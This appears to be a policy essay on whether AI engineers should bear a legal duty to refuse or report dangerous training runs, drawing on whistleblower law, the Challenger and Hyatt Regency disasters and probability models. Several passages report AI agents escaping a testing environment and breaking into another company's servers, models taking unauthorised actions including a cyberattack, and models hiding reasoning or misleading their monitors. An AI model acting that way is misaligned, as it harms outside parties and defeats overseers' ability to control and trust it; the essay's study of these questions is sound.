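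A legal duty can improve an employee's bargaining position as well as expose her to punishment. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made general counsel responsible for overseeing new internal controls and reporting misconduct. *In-House Lawyers and the Impact of Crisis-Driven Financial Legislation* found that, after the Act, general counsel who had been at their companies longer received larger pay rises. New legal duties might make engineers more valuable too, but higher pay would give them more to lose by refusing, especially if it came in unvested shares.

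### When an employer may dismiss someone for refusing

In most of the United States, a company can dismiss an engineer for refusing to finish a training run unless a legal exception protects her. Every state except Montana follows employment at will, under which an employer can dismiss a worker at any time and without a reason, unless a contract provides otherwise (Ali 2026, *Filling in the Gap*). Many workers think they have more protection than this, so some engineers may refuse without realising how easily they can be dismissed.

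The main exception that courts have created began with a 1959 California case. The Teamsters union ordered an employee to lie to a state legislative committee and fired him when he refused. The court let him sue because perjury is a crime, and letting employers punish people for refusing to commit it would harm public policy. Most states now allow similar claims by employees who refuse to break the law, perform an important public obligation, exercise a legal right or blow the whistle. Courts usually require a clear public policy, and many accept only one stated in a statute or constitution.

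That requirement leaves a large gap for dangerous but legal work. Ali describes Catherine Coward, a nurse in Georgia, who told her managers that severe understaffing had made a patient's suicide attempt possible. They fired her. Her claim under the state's whistleblower statute failed because understaffing was not illegal, and Georgia does not recognise the public policy exception. In Ohio, two dental workers lost a similar statutory claim after reporting a dentist who came to work hungover and injured a patient, but the court let their public policy claim continue.

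*Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980) comes closer to the engineer's situation. Grace Pierce, a doctor at a drug company in New Jersey, objected to testing a liquid medicine on patients because it contained a large amount of saccharin, which some scientists suspected of causing cancer. Her colleagues were willing to go ahead. After the company took her off the project, she resigned and sued, arguing that the Hippocratic oath had obliged her to refuse.

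The New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that employees can sue if their dismissal violates a clear public policy, and that a professional code of ethics can sometimes express such a policy. But it rejected Pierce's claim because the oath did not clearly forbid research on which doctors disagreed, and because the company still needed the Food and Drug Administration's permission before giving the medicine to anyone. The court also feared chaos if one doctor could decide, on grounds of conscience, whether a research project continued.

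An engineer with alarming but disputed test results would get much the same answer. A specific professional rule against continuing after such results would help her, because the court allowed for claims based on ethical codes that are clear enough. She could also point out that no regulator has to approve a training run before it finishes, whereas the court in Pierce's case could rely on the Food and Drug Administration to prevent harm.

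California, where many AI developers are based, has put part of the exception into a statute. Labor Code section 1102.5(c) forbids employers from retaliating against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would violate a state or federal statute, or a local, state or federal regulation. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a state appeals court held that the activity must actually have been unlawful. An employee who refuses because of a reasonable mistake about the law therefore has no claim under that subsection.

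The neighbouring subsection on reporting protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that she is disclosing a violation, even if she is wrong. California law could therefore protect an engineer if she reports the run but not if she refuses to work on it, even with the same evidence.

Her best argument for refusing might come from the company's promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a framework requires a certain test and her manager orders her to skip it, obeying could help the company break the law. But if the framework permits the run, she is in the same position as Pierce.

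A few courts have looked beyond breaches of a particular statute. In *Gardner v. Loomis Armored* (1996), an armoured-truck driver left his vehicle, against company rules, to help a woman threatened with a knife. The company dismissed him, and the Washington Supreme Court held that public policy protected him because he was trying to save a life. Ali uses this case to argue that courts should protect every employee who raises a public health or safety concern inside the company, whether or not the danger is illegal. Such a rule would have protected Coward, and it would help an engineer who told her manager about alarming test results, but it would not clearly protect her if she then refused to continue.

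### Reporting can cost a job too

In a 2013 survey that Kim cites, 21% of American workers who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. If the engineer had the same chance of losing her $4 million in shares, her expected loss would be $840,000. The survey covered misconduct of all kinds, however. Her risk could be lower than 21% because retaliation can be milder than dismissal, or higher because probably few of those workers were challenging their company's most valuable project.

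An engineer whose job is to look for dangers may have less legal protection than a colleague who finds one by accident. *The Garcetti Virus* (Modesitt, 2011) describes the job duties exclusion, under which some courts refuse whistleblower protection to people who report wrongdoing as part of their normal work. Under this rule, a company could legally dismiss an internal safety inspector for telling his boss about illegal conduct he found during an inspection.

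The rule began in cases about federal employees. It gained influence after *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), in which the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what government employees say as part of their official duties. That decision concerned the Constitution and did not apply to private companies, but employers began asking courts to apply the same limit to state whistleblower statutes, and sometimes succeeded. Modesitt objects that the rule removes protection from the employees most likely to find wrongdoing.

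Since 2014, California's general whistleblower law has protected disclosures even when making them is part of the employee's job. Congress largely ended the exclusion of such disclosures from federal employees' protections in 2012. In other states, protection for an engineer who runs an AI developer's safety tests may depend on how local courts read the state's statute.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported that OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni about a week before the dispute became public on 8 October 2026. OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

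The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

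Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further detail about what the researchers had done.

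These accounts show why protection from retaliation is difficult to enforce, though they do not settle who was right. Evidence of danger at an AI developer is usually confidential, so a company that dismisses someone for sharing it can often cite a breach of its information policy, and a court may need years to decide whether that was the real reason. Protection also depends on who receives the report. An outside evaluator such as METR is not on SB 53's list of people and authorities who may receive protected reports of catastrophic risk.

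Reporting still has a practical advantage over refusing because an engineer can sometimes do it anonymously, whereas her manager would know at once if she refused to finish a training run. If an anonymous report carried only a 10% chance of costing her the shares, she would lose $400,000 on average instead of $2 million. But if only four people had seen the test results, her manager might soon guess who had reported them.

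## Does one engineer's refusal stop the work?

If the engineer accepts the risk to her job and refuses to finish the training run, her manager can ask a colleague to finish it. Kraakman's worry that wrongdoers will contract around honest gatekeepers is even more serious inside a company. A listed company whose auditor refuses to sign has to find another firm, pay it to learn the accounts and tell investors about the change. An AI company needs no new contract, because the colleague already works there and knows the code, and people outside the company are unlikely to notice the switch.

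An engineer's refusal stops the run only if everyone else who could finish it refuses too. It may still delay the run or persuade her manager to reconsider.

### Ten engineers who could finish the run

Suppose ten engineers could finish the run, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. Assume for now that they decide independently. If any one of them can do the work alone, the run stops only if all ten refuse, which has a probability of 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If the run needs at least six of them, it stops when five or more refuse, which has a probability of about 3%.

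The run is much more likely to stop if the company needs particular people to agree. If three of the engineers must each sign before the run can continue, the probability that all three agree is 0.8 cubed, or about 51%, so the run stops about 49% of the time.

At least one report is even more likely. If each of the ten independently has a 20% chance of reporting the danger, the chance that they all stay silent is 0.8^10, or about 11%, which leaves about an 89% chance that somebody reports it. That chance could be higher if they can report anonymously.

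A regulator would have to halt the run after about 55% of such reports to stop it as often as the three signatures would. But it would have to act on only about 4% of those reports to stop the run more often than a refusal that needs half the engineers.

With so many substitutes, even very brave engineers would struggle to block the run by refusing. If ten engineers could do the work, each would have to be 93% likely to refuse for the run to have an even chance of stopping. If only two could do it, each would have to be 71% likely to refuse.

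In practice the engineers would not decide independently. They would see the same test results, discuss them and hold the same kind of unvested shares. Under a licensing law like Sharma's, they would also owe the same duty. The table shows what happens as their choices become more alike while the average engineer's chance of acting stays at 20%. In the middle column, there is a 20% chance that the danger looks obvious to everyone. Each engineer is 80% likely to act if it does and 5% likely to act otherwise. In the last column, all ten make the same choice.

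| What has to happen | Independent choices | Partly aligned choices | Identical choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten refuse | 1 in 10 million | 2% | 20% |
| At least five refuse | 3% | 20% | 20% |
| At least one of three signatories refuses | 49% | 31% | 20% |
| At least one of the ten reports | 89% | 52% | 20% |

Engineers who think alike are more likely to refuse together, but also more likely to all stay silent. A system that relies on one report or one withheld signature therefore works better when the engineers think differently from each other.

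A shared duty would presumably make each engineer more willing to refuse and make their choices more alike. If it raised each of ten engineers' chance of refusing from 20% to 80%, and they still decided independently, at least five would refuse 99% of the time, but all ten would refuse only 11% of the time. So a duty to refuse could work well for a task that needs a large team, but a single engineer who ignored it could still finish a task that needs one person.

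In *safety researchers should take public stance*, a LessWrong forum discussion, someone who works on making Anthropic's models more capable considered whether to quit. The writer said they would "probably quit for decision theory reasons" if many people at other companies felt the same. If many people reason alike, each can treat the decision to quit as a decision for the whole group. The writer stayed, doubting that any meaningful group elsewhere was deciding that way.

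### The Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, the day before the space shuttle Challenger was due to launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, heard that the night would be unusually cold. The rockets' joints relied on rubber seals called O-rings, and the engineers feared that cold O-rings would seal too slowly. Thiokol advised NASA not to launch until the O-rings had reached 53°F (12°C), but the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C).

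Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's rocket motor project, joined the discussion from the launch site in Florida. According to his notes, published by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, one NASA official said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's advice. Another complained that NASA would never manage 24 launches a year with a 53°F limit. But McDonald also recalled an official saying that he would not consider flying without Thiokol's agreement, which made the company a gatekeeper.

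Thiokol's managers left the call to talk among themselves. About half an hour later they returned and recommended launching, saying the evidence about temperature was inconclusive. When NASA asked for the recommendation in writing, McDonald refused to sign it and said it would have to come from Thiokol's plant in Utah. Joe Kilminster, a vice president who had declined to recommend a launch earlier that evening, signed it instead. His fax arrived at 11:27 p.m. Challenger broke apart shortly after take-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

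NASA wanted a signature from Thiokol, but it did not have to be McDonald's. His refusal could have blocked the launch only if every other manager who could sign for the company had also refused.

McDonald also kept arguing after the company changed its advice. He gave the NASA managers three reasons to postpone: the O-rings, the storm battering the booster recovery ships, and the ice expected around the launch pad. They told him these were not his problems but said they would pass them on. Later he heard them discuss the ships and the ice by phone with other officials. He did not hear them mention the O-rings, though he was waiting by the fax machine for part of that time.

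According to the Presidential Commission, the officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers were still opposed. Stanley Reinartz, a NASA project manager, testified that he chose not to take the matter to the next level of management. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

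Reporting directly to one of those officials might therefore have saved the crew. But McDonald's warnings had to pass through managers who had just argued against Thiokol's advice, so the case supports a reporting channel that bypasses the project's managers.

### Employees who act together

A refusal is more likely to stop the work if engineers agree to act together. The best-known example at an AI company is the 2018 protest by Google employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The protest changed what Google did, and the company did not renew the contract in 2019, but the work continued elsewhere. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* reports that the data company Palantir took it over, and that Maven later became the Pentagon's route to using Anthropic's AI in classified settings.

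In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* describes support for Anthropic from employees at other companies. More than 100 of Google's AI staff asked the company's chief scientist to adopt similar limits. Separately, 175 Google employees and nearly 50 from OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to stand together. The letter eventually drew nearly 1,000 signatures from Google and over 100 from OpenAI, according to Lovely. In April hundreds of Google's AI researchers asked their chief executive to refuse all classified military work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

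The Trump administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to let the Pentagon put its AI to "any lawful use". Google, OpenAI and five other companies then agreed to those terms. But Lovely adds that the government was becoming more dependent on Anthropic because of the hacking ability of its unreleased Mythos model, and that both sides were reportedly trying to resolve the dispute. Anthropic could bargain because it had something the government could not easily get elsewhere.

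The letters tell us little about whether refusal works, because the signatories asked their executives to refuse and did not stop working themselves.

Google DeepMind employees in the UK voted in 2026 to form a union, the first at a leading AI company. They wanted an independent ethics body, a promise not to build technology meant mainly to injure people, and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. If Google said no, they were considering "research strikes", in which staff would avoid work likely to improve products such as Gemini, Google's AI model, while still making minor updates so that managers would not notice.

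A research strike would withhold work Google needs, and managers would find it hard to replace strikers they could not identify. The strike might slow the next model, but it would not block a training run that someone outside the union could finish. The right to refuse would make it safer for an engineer to refuse, but Google could replace her just as easily.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for ways to slow automated AI development. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response. But their models had also just taken unauthorised actions outside the companies, including a cyberattack, so both companies had good reason to pause even without the letter. OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful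 model on 28 August.

### Should the cautious resign?

An engineer who resigns withholds all her future work, but the company can replace her, just as it could if she refused a single task. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the post in which Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

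Nolan reported that both companies were still working on more powerful models, so the loss of Coxon's labour did not stop the work. His warning had a larger effect. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead research teams at Anthropic, publicly confirmed parts of his account without resigning. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk, which grew further when the chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

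The resignation therefore worked much like a report to the public, and Coxon was lucky in his timing. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, notes that people had been giving similar warnings for years without reaching much beyond their own community. He thinks this one spread because recent incidents and AI breakthroughs had made the public more willing to listen. Engineers who resign later cannot count on the public being as receptive.

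Other safety staff left at about the same time. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, the outside evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

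On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told safety-minded employees of frontier AI companies to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) accepted that there are good reasons to stay, since employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of shipping the next model. Bengio also has an interest in the answer, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, and he wrote in the letter that it needed people like his readers.

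Others who worry about AI risk reply that if cautious engineers leave, the company will replace them with people who are almost as good at the work and much less worried about it. Suppose two of the ten engineers are cautious and each has a 60% chance of reporting a serious danger, while the other eight each have a 10% chance. The chance that at least one of the ten reports it is about 93%. If the company replaces the two cautious engineers with people like the other eight, that chance falls to about 65%. The chance that all ten refuse is negligible either way.

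This is a good argument for staying only if cautious engineers would speak up. In an interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon described colleagues who had accepted the race and just tried to make their own work as safe as possible. If years among such colleagues have cut a cautious engineer's chance of reporting from 60% to 10%, the public loses nothing when she leaves, and may gain a critic who can speak more freely.

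### When AI writes the code

Lovely calls researchers at the leading AI companies irreplaceable for now, and cites pay packages worth a billion dollars as evidence. He expects them to lose this leverage once AI systems can do AI research on their own, because companies could then buy computer chips instead of hiring people.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that part of this change has already happened. The company reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its AI model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a post that September, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's models.

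An engineer at such a company who refuses to write code for a training run withholds little, because a colleague can get Claude to write it. Her judgement may be harder to replace. Engineers increasingly tell Claude what to build and review the result, and people still lead most of the research. For now, refusing to direct or approve the work could hinder the company more than refusing to write the code.

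If AI takes over most of the work, fewer people may be able to stop it, but each of them could matter more. Suppose a training run used to need at least one of ten engineers to cooperate and now needs at least one of three reviewers, so it stops only if all of them refuse. If each person independently has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that the run stops rises from about one in ten million to 0.8%. But if each person also has a 20% chance of reporting the danger, the chance that at least one does falls from 89% to 49%, because fewer people know about it.

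That small improvement in the odds of refusal disappears if the company can do without human reviewers, who are already under pressure. Anthropic reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500. Reading them all in an eight-hour day would leave her about six seconds per line. The company will be tempted to let her skim the code or let another AI system review it. Human approval will then remain scarce only if the company insists on it or a law requires a named person's signature.

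An AI system might also refuse to help with a dangerous run. Copies of the same model would tend to make the same choice, so the company could not get around a refusal by asking another copy. But it could retrain the model or use a different one.

Claude's estimated share of research leadership rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. If a licensing law took two years to pass and take effect, engineers might by then have lost much of the leverage that a duty to refuse relies on.

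### Whether being replaceable is an excuse

An engineer who knows that a colleague would finish the run may conclude that she might as well finish it herself. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each bandit steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager this time, but the villagers go just as hungry.

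Glover concluded that a contribution too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the total harm. If a hundred engineers contribute equally to a training run whose expected harm is $200 million, each engineer's share is $2 million, even if none can identify anything her own work changed.

The example does not fully answer the engineer, because her excuse is that someone else would do her share. If one bandit had stayed at home and another had taken his place, the villagers would have lost just as many beans. The usual reply is that people are responsible for what they do, as well as for the difference they make. A getaway driver is still guilty even if the robbers could easily have found another driver. Glover discussed a similar principle, drawn from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a person may be unable to keep an evil out of the world but can refuse to let it come through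 him.

A duty to refuse may protect the engineer's conscience but leave the public worse off if her replacement would skip the remaining safety tests. That risk gives her a reason to stay if she will insist on the tests, but it does not excuse her if she stays and does exactly what her replacement would have done.

A legislator could accept all of this and still have little reason to impose a duty to refuse. An engineer may deserve punishment for helping to finish a dangerous run, but the threat of punishment protects the public only if it also deters the colleagues who could replace her.

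## Does an engineer see enough to know when to refuse?

The threat of punishment can make engineers refuse dangerous work only if they can tell which work is dangerous. At a large AI developer, different teams may choose the training data, run the training, test the model, protect it from theft and connect it to products. The danger may be visible only to someone who knows what several teams have found.

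Suppose a company is training a model to find and fix flaws in software. The data team adds thousands of records of past break-ins. The training team rewards the model for persisting with difficult tasks. Testers notice that it sometimes keeps going after being told to stop, and a security engineer knows that the test computers are still connected to the internet. Each fact has an innocent explanation or an easy remedy, but together they mean that the model could break into another company's computers and be hard to stop.

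*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same problem among companies that supply different parts of an AI system. Some keep what they know confidential, and others do not realise they have created a risk. Some risks arise only from how the parts interact, and appear only when a customer starts using the system. Colleagues in one company can share information more easily than separate firms can, but only if they know somebody else needs it.

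### How engineers understand their share of the work

Since the 1970s, programmers have deliberately divided large systems into modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing what is inside. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects about how this affects their sense of responsibility. The engineers consistently accepted that AI could do harm, but thought that dealing with it was someone else's job, almost always outside their own team.

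Engineers who made general tools tended to blame the people who used them. One compared himself to someone who sells pipe-making equipment to a customer who then makes gun barrels. Another, who had built translation demos from existing components, did not take full responsibility for those components and expected the client who ran the eventual service to deal with any bias. Engineers closer to the customer could see more, but did not always want to. The technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for defence clients said programme managers acted as a buffer, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

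A client asked one engineer's team for what it called "object tracking", but when she looked at the client's videos, she saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night. The software would have recorded their breaks as doing nothing. Her team kept putting the project off until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person who inspected the videos, so the team's quiet refusal may have depended on one person looking beyond the project's name.

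The interviews mainly concerned engineers several steps away from the final user. Staff at a company that builds and runs its own models may see more. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) and *No One to Blame* (2026) also argue that dividing the work dilutes responsibility, but both cite these interviews, so they are not independent confirmation. A separate study of 40 developers, *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), found that the developers had some authority to intervene but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making.

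*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) describes engineers who saw problems clearly but could not fix them. The researchers collected 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Military uses were the most common concern, followed by privacy. One engineer realised that rounding map coordinates would wrongly deny some people insurance, and he proposed a fix. The client told him to do the work as ordered, and his manager threatened to fire him.

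That study recruited people who already had ethical concerns, so it cannot show how many of their colleagues had missed a problem. Many of the problems were also visible in a single feature or in the purpose of the product. An engineer who writes navigation software for a military drone can know that the drone may kill someone without seeing another team's test results, whereas the engineer with the dangerous training run might need those results to recognize the danger.

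An engineer who sees the harm may still not refuse. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said that if their work put them in a compromising position, they would ignore it. Some of those with regrets may have known about the harm from the start, though others may have understood it only afterwards.

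### How often one warning sign is wrong

Suppose 1% of AI projects are dangerous, and a warning sign appears in 90% of the dangerous projects and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, 10 are dangerous and 9 of those show the sign, as do 99 of the 990 harmless projects. An engineer who sees the sign therefore has about an 8% chance (9 in 108) of working on a dangerous project. If everyone who saw it refused, and every refusal worked, they would stop 11 harmless projects for each dangerous one.

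Further signs help a great deal if they are independent:

| Signs found | Dangerous projects showing them (out of 10) | Harmless projects showing them (out of 990) | Chance that such a project is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Two | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| Three | 7.3 | 1 | 88% |

Waiting for all three signs prevents nearly all the false alarms, but it also misses 27% of the dangerous projects.

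Suppose three engineers have each found one of the signs. Each thinks there is an 8% chance of danger, but the chance given all their evidence is 88%. None of them has strong grounds to refuse, but a regulator who received all three reports would have strong grounds to stop the project. This is the best argument for sending suspicions to someone who can pool them, as banks do under money-laundering law.

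The regulator does not need every report. If each of the three engineers has a 50% chance of reporting, the regulator receives all three reports only about 13% of the time, but at least one about 88% of the time. A regulator who can demand the company's records can then look for the other signs. But the company must have kept those records, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that poor record-keeping across AI supply chains makes it hard to trace where something went wrong.

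Pooling also works badly if the signs are not independent, since two tests may react to the same harmless quirk. If half of the harmless projects that show one sign also show another, finding both means only a 14% chance of danger, instead of the 45% it would be if the signs were independent. Whoever receives reports from three engineers has to work out whether they found different problems or the same one.

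Engineers could pool their knowledge themselves. If the three discussed their results over lunch, each would conclude that the project was probably dangerous, and they could refuse together. For a similar reason, Tuch (2010), in *Multiple Gatekeepers*, suggests compelling the lawyers, bankers and accountants on a business deal to cooperate. An engineer's limited view is therefore a weaker objection to refusal where staff can discuss their results freely.

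Even an 8% chance of harm may justify cancelling a project if the harm is large enough. If cancelling costs the public $1 billion in lost benefits, it is worthwhile when the harm would exceed $12 billion. An investigation that costs $10 million and reliably finds the danger would be worthwhile for any harm above $120 million. One warning sign therefore justifies a report in many cases where it would not justify a refusal.

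Huang (2023), in *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior*, explains that gatekeepers may turn away too many harmless cases because refusing protects them from liability, while much of the harm falls on other people. Banks that reject undocumented customers, for example, can leave them without proper access to financial services. Engineers who feared prison might also be overcautious, but without that fear, the risk to their jobs would discourage needless refusals.

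### What an engineer would have to know

Legislators have to decide how sure an engineer must be before she has a duty to refuse or report. They could apply the duty when she knows that a project is dangerous, when she reasonably believes it, or when she merely suspects it. Courts do not convert these words into percentages, but the example gives a rough idea of what each would require:

| The duty applies when she | Evidence that might be enough | How she could avoid the duty |
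|---|---|---|
| Knows of the danger | Three signs (88%), or something more conclusive | Stop testing before the evidence becomes conclusive |
| Reasonably believes there is a danger | Two signs (45%) or three | Stop after one sign |
| Suspects a danger | One sign (8%) | Avoid the first test |

If an engineer has seen one sign of danger, a second test has a one in six chance of revealing another, which would raise the chance of danger to 45%. Otherwise the chance falls to about 1%. But suppose that two signs would oblige her to refuse, and that refusing would cost her $2 million on average, as in the earlier example of the unvested shares. Running the test would then cost her about $333,000 on average. A duty based on reasonable belief therefore gives her a reason to stop testing when another test would be most useful.

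A duty to report suspicions does less to discourage her from running the second test. She already has to report after the first sign, so the second test creates no new duty and might show that the project is harmless. She still has a reason to avoid the first test, which has about an 11% chance of revealing a sign. If an anonymous report would cost her $400,000 on average, the expected cost of that test is about $43,000, much less than $333,000.

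Courts can limit this kind of avoidance through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. The doctrine might apply to a manager who saw three signs and cancelled the fourth test. It would probably not apply to an engineer who saw one sign and skipped the second test, because a probability of 8% is too low to count as strong suspicion.

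Reasonable belief is also hard to judge because two careful people can draw different conclusions from the same test without either misreading it. The 8% figure assumes that 1% of projects are dangerous. An engineer who thinks that 10% are dangerous would put the chance at 50% after one sign, while a manager who thinks that one in a thousand is dangerous would put it at about 1%. To decide whether the engineer's belief was reasonable, a court would have to choose a starting figure for the share of projects that are dangerous, and there are too few past disasters to supply one.

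### How a company could keep its engineers from knowing

A company that feared refusals could give each of the three signs to a different engineer and forbid them to discuss their results. Each would still see only an 8% chance of danger, so a duty to refuse based on reasonable belief might never apply to anyone.

Splitting up the results would not work as well against a duty to report suspicions, because all three engineers would still have to report and a regulator could combine what they sent. To prevent those reports, the company would have to order fewer tests or hide what the results meant, for instance by giving testers scores without telling them which were worrying.

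Honest companies restrict access too, to protect their models from theft and their plans from competitors. A regulator would therefore struggle to prove that a particular restriction was meant to keep engineers ignorant.

Companies can also narrow what engineers see without trying to avoid any law. The virtual-reality company was changing its procedures so that the technical lead would no longer join conversations with customers, and he welcomed the change. Another engineer interviewed by Widder and Nafus learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but wished engineers could have taken part in it.

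Legislators could make one person responsible for seeing the whole project. Missouri already had such a rule for structural engineers when two walkways collapsed at a Kansas City hotel.

### The Hyatt Regency collapse

On 17 July 1981, the second- and fourth-floor walkways of the Hyatt Regency Hotel fell into a crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The firm G.C.E. had done the structural engineering. Its president, Jack Gillum, had put his professional seal on the drawings, and an employee, Daniel Duncan, had run the project day to day.

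The Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) recounts what went wrong. In the original design, both walkways hung from the same steel rods, which ran from the ceiling through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway. The steel fabricator, Havens, found this awkward to make and proposed hanging the fourth-floor walkway from the ceiling and the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one. The change doubled the load on the fourth-floor connections, where the rods met the walkway's beams. Duncan approved it without doing the necessary calculations.

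Duncan testified that he had expected Havens to design the connections. Havens thought Duncan's drawings showed finished designs. Rechtien (2014) points out in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* that either could have done the work, but neither did because the drawings were unclear. When a technician at G.C.E. noticed the change and asked about it, Duncan told him the two arrangements were basically the same. According to the National Bureau of Standards (1982), the connection it examined had only 31% of the strength expected under the city's building code. Even the original arrangement would have had only about 60%.

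The engineers had another chance to find the fault after the hotel's atrium roof collapsed during construction. The owner paid G.C.E. to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm checked only the roof steel, but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

Missouri's licensing board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate. Gillum objected that he had no authority over Havens's employees and so could not be responsible for their drawings. An AI engineer could say the same about another team's work. The court held that under Missouri law, an engineer who seals any of a project's plans is responsible for the whole engineering project, unless he disclaims particular documents in writing. Engineers customarily left some connections to fabricators, but the court ruled that custom could not override the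 statute. Missouri's rule was therefore stricter than the customary care test that Sharma wants for AI engineers.

The court recognised that several acts and omissions had combined to make the walkways unsafe, and that any one of them might have been harmless alone. It therefore judged the engineers' conduct as a whole. It also held that the board could have disciplined them even if the walkways had never fallen.

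Duncan had assured the architects that the new arrangement was safe without knowing whether it was, and the court held that this was enough to discipline him even if he did not know the assurance was false. A duty based on knowledge or belief gives engineers a reason not to look, but a rule like the one applied to Duncan would give an engineer who had to vouch for a training run a reason to do the second test before she signed.

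The engineers' own professional society, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), was more lenient. According to ASCE (2007), its board found its member "vicariously responsible" for the tragedy but not guilty of gross negligence, and suspended his membership for three years. Any licensing scheme that leaves discipline to the profession risks similar leniency.

Missouri's way of handling divided knowledge would suit a senior technical manager better than an ordinary AI engineer. Gillum ran the firm, so he could have ordered someone to check the connections, or withheld his seal until they had. Whoever signed off on a training run would need a legal right to see every relevant result, and the law would have to ensure that someone else took responsibility for any part the signatory disclaimed.

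Duncan and Gillum could also have found the fault by calculating the load and comparing it with a building code. The person responsible for a training run could see every test result and still be unsure, because engineers have no comparable code for a half-trained model. Making someone responsible also doesn't ensure that they check. Gillum sealed drawings that he had not properly checked, and he lost his licence only after 114 people had died.

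### AI employees who see the danger

Some employees of AI developers evidently learn about danger despite the division of work. The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

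People who talk to journalists may be more worried than their colleagues, and the report gives no count of employees on either side. Some of the insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. An engineer who is sure a model should not be released may still be unsure whether to refuse to train it, because the company could keep it for internal use. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

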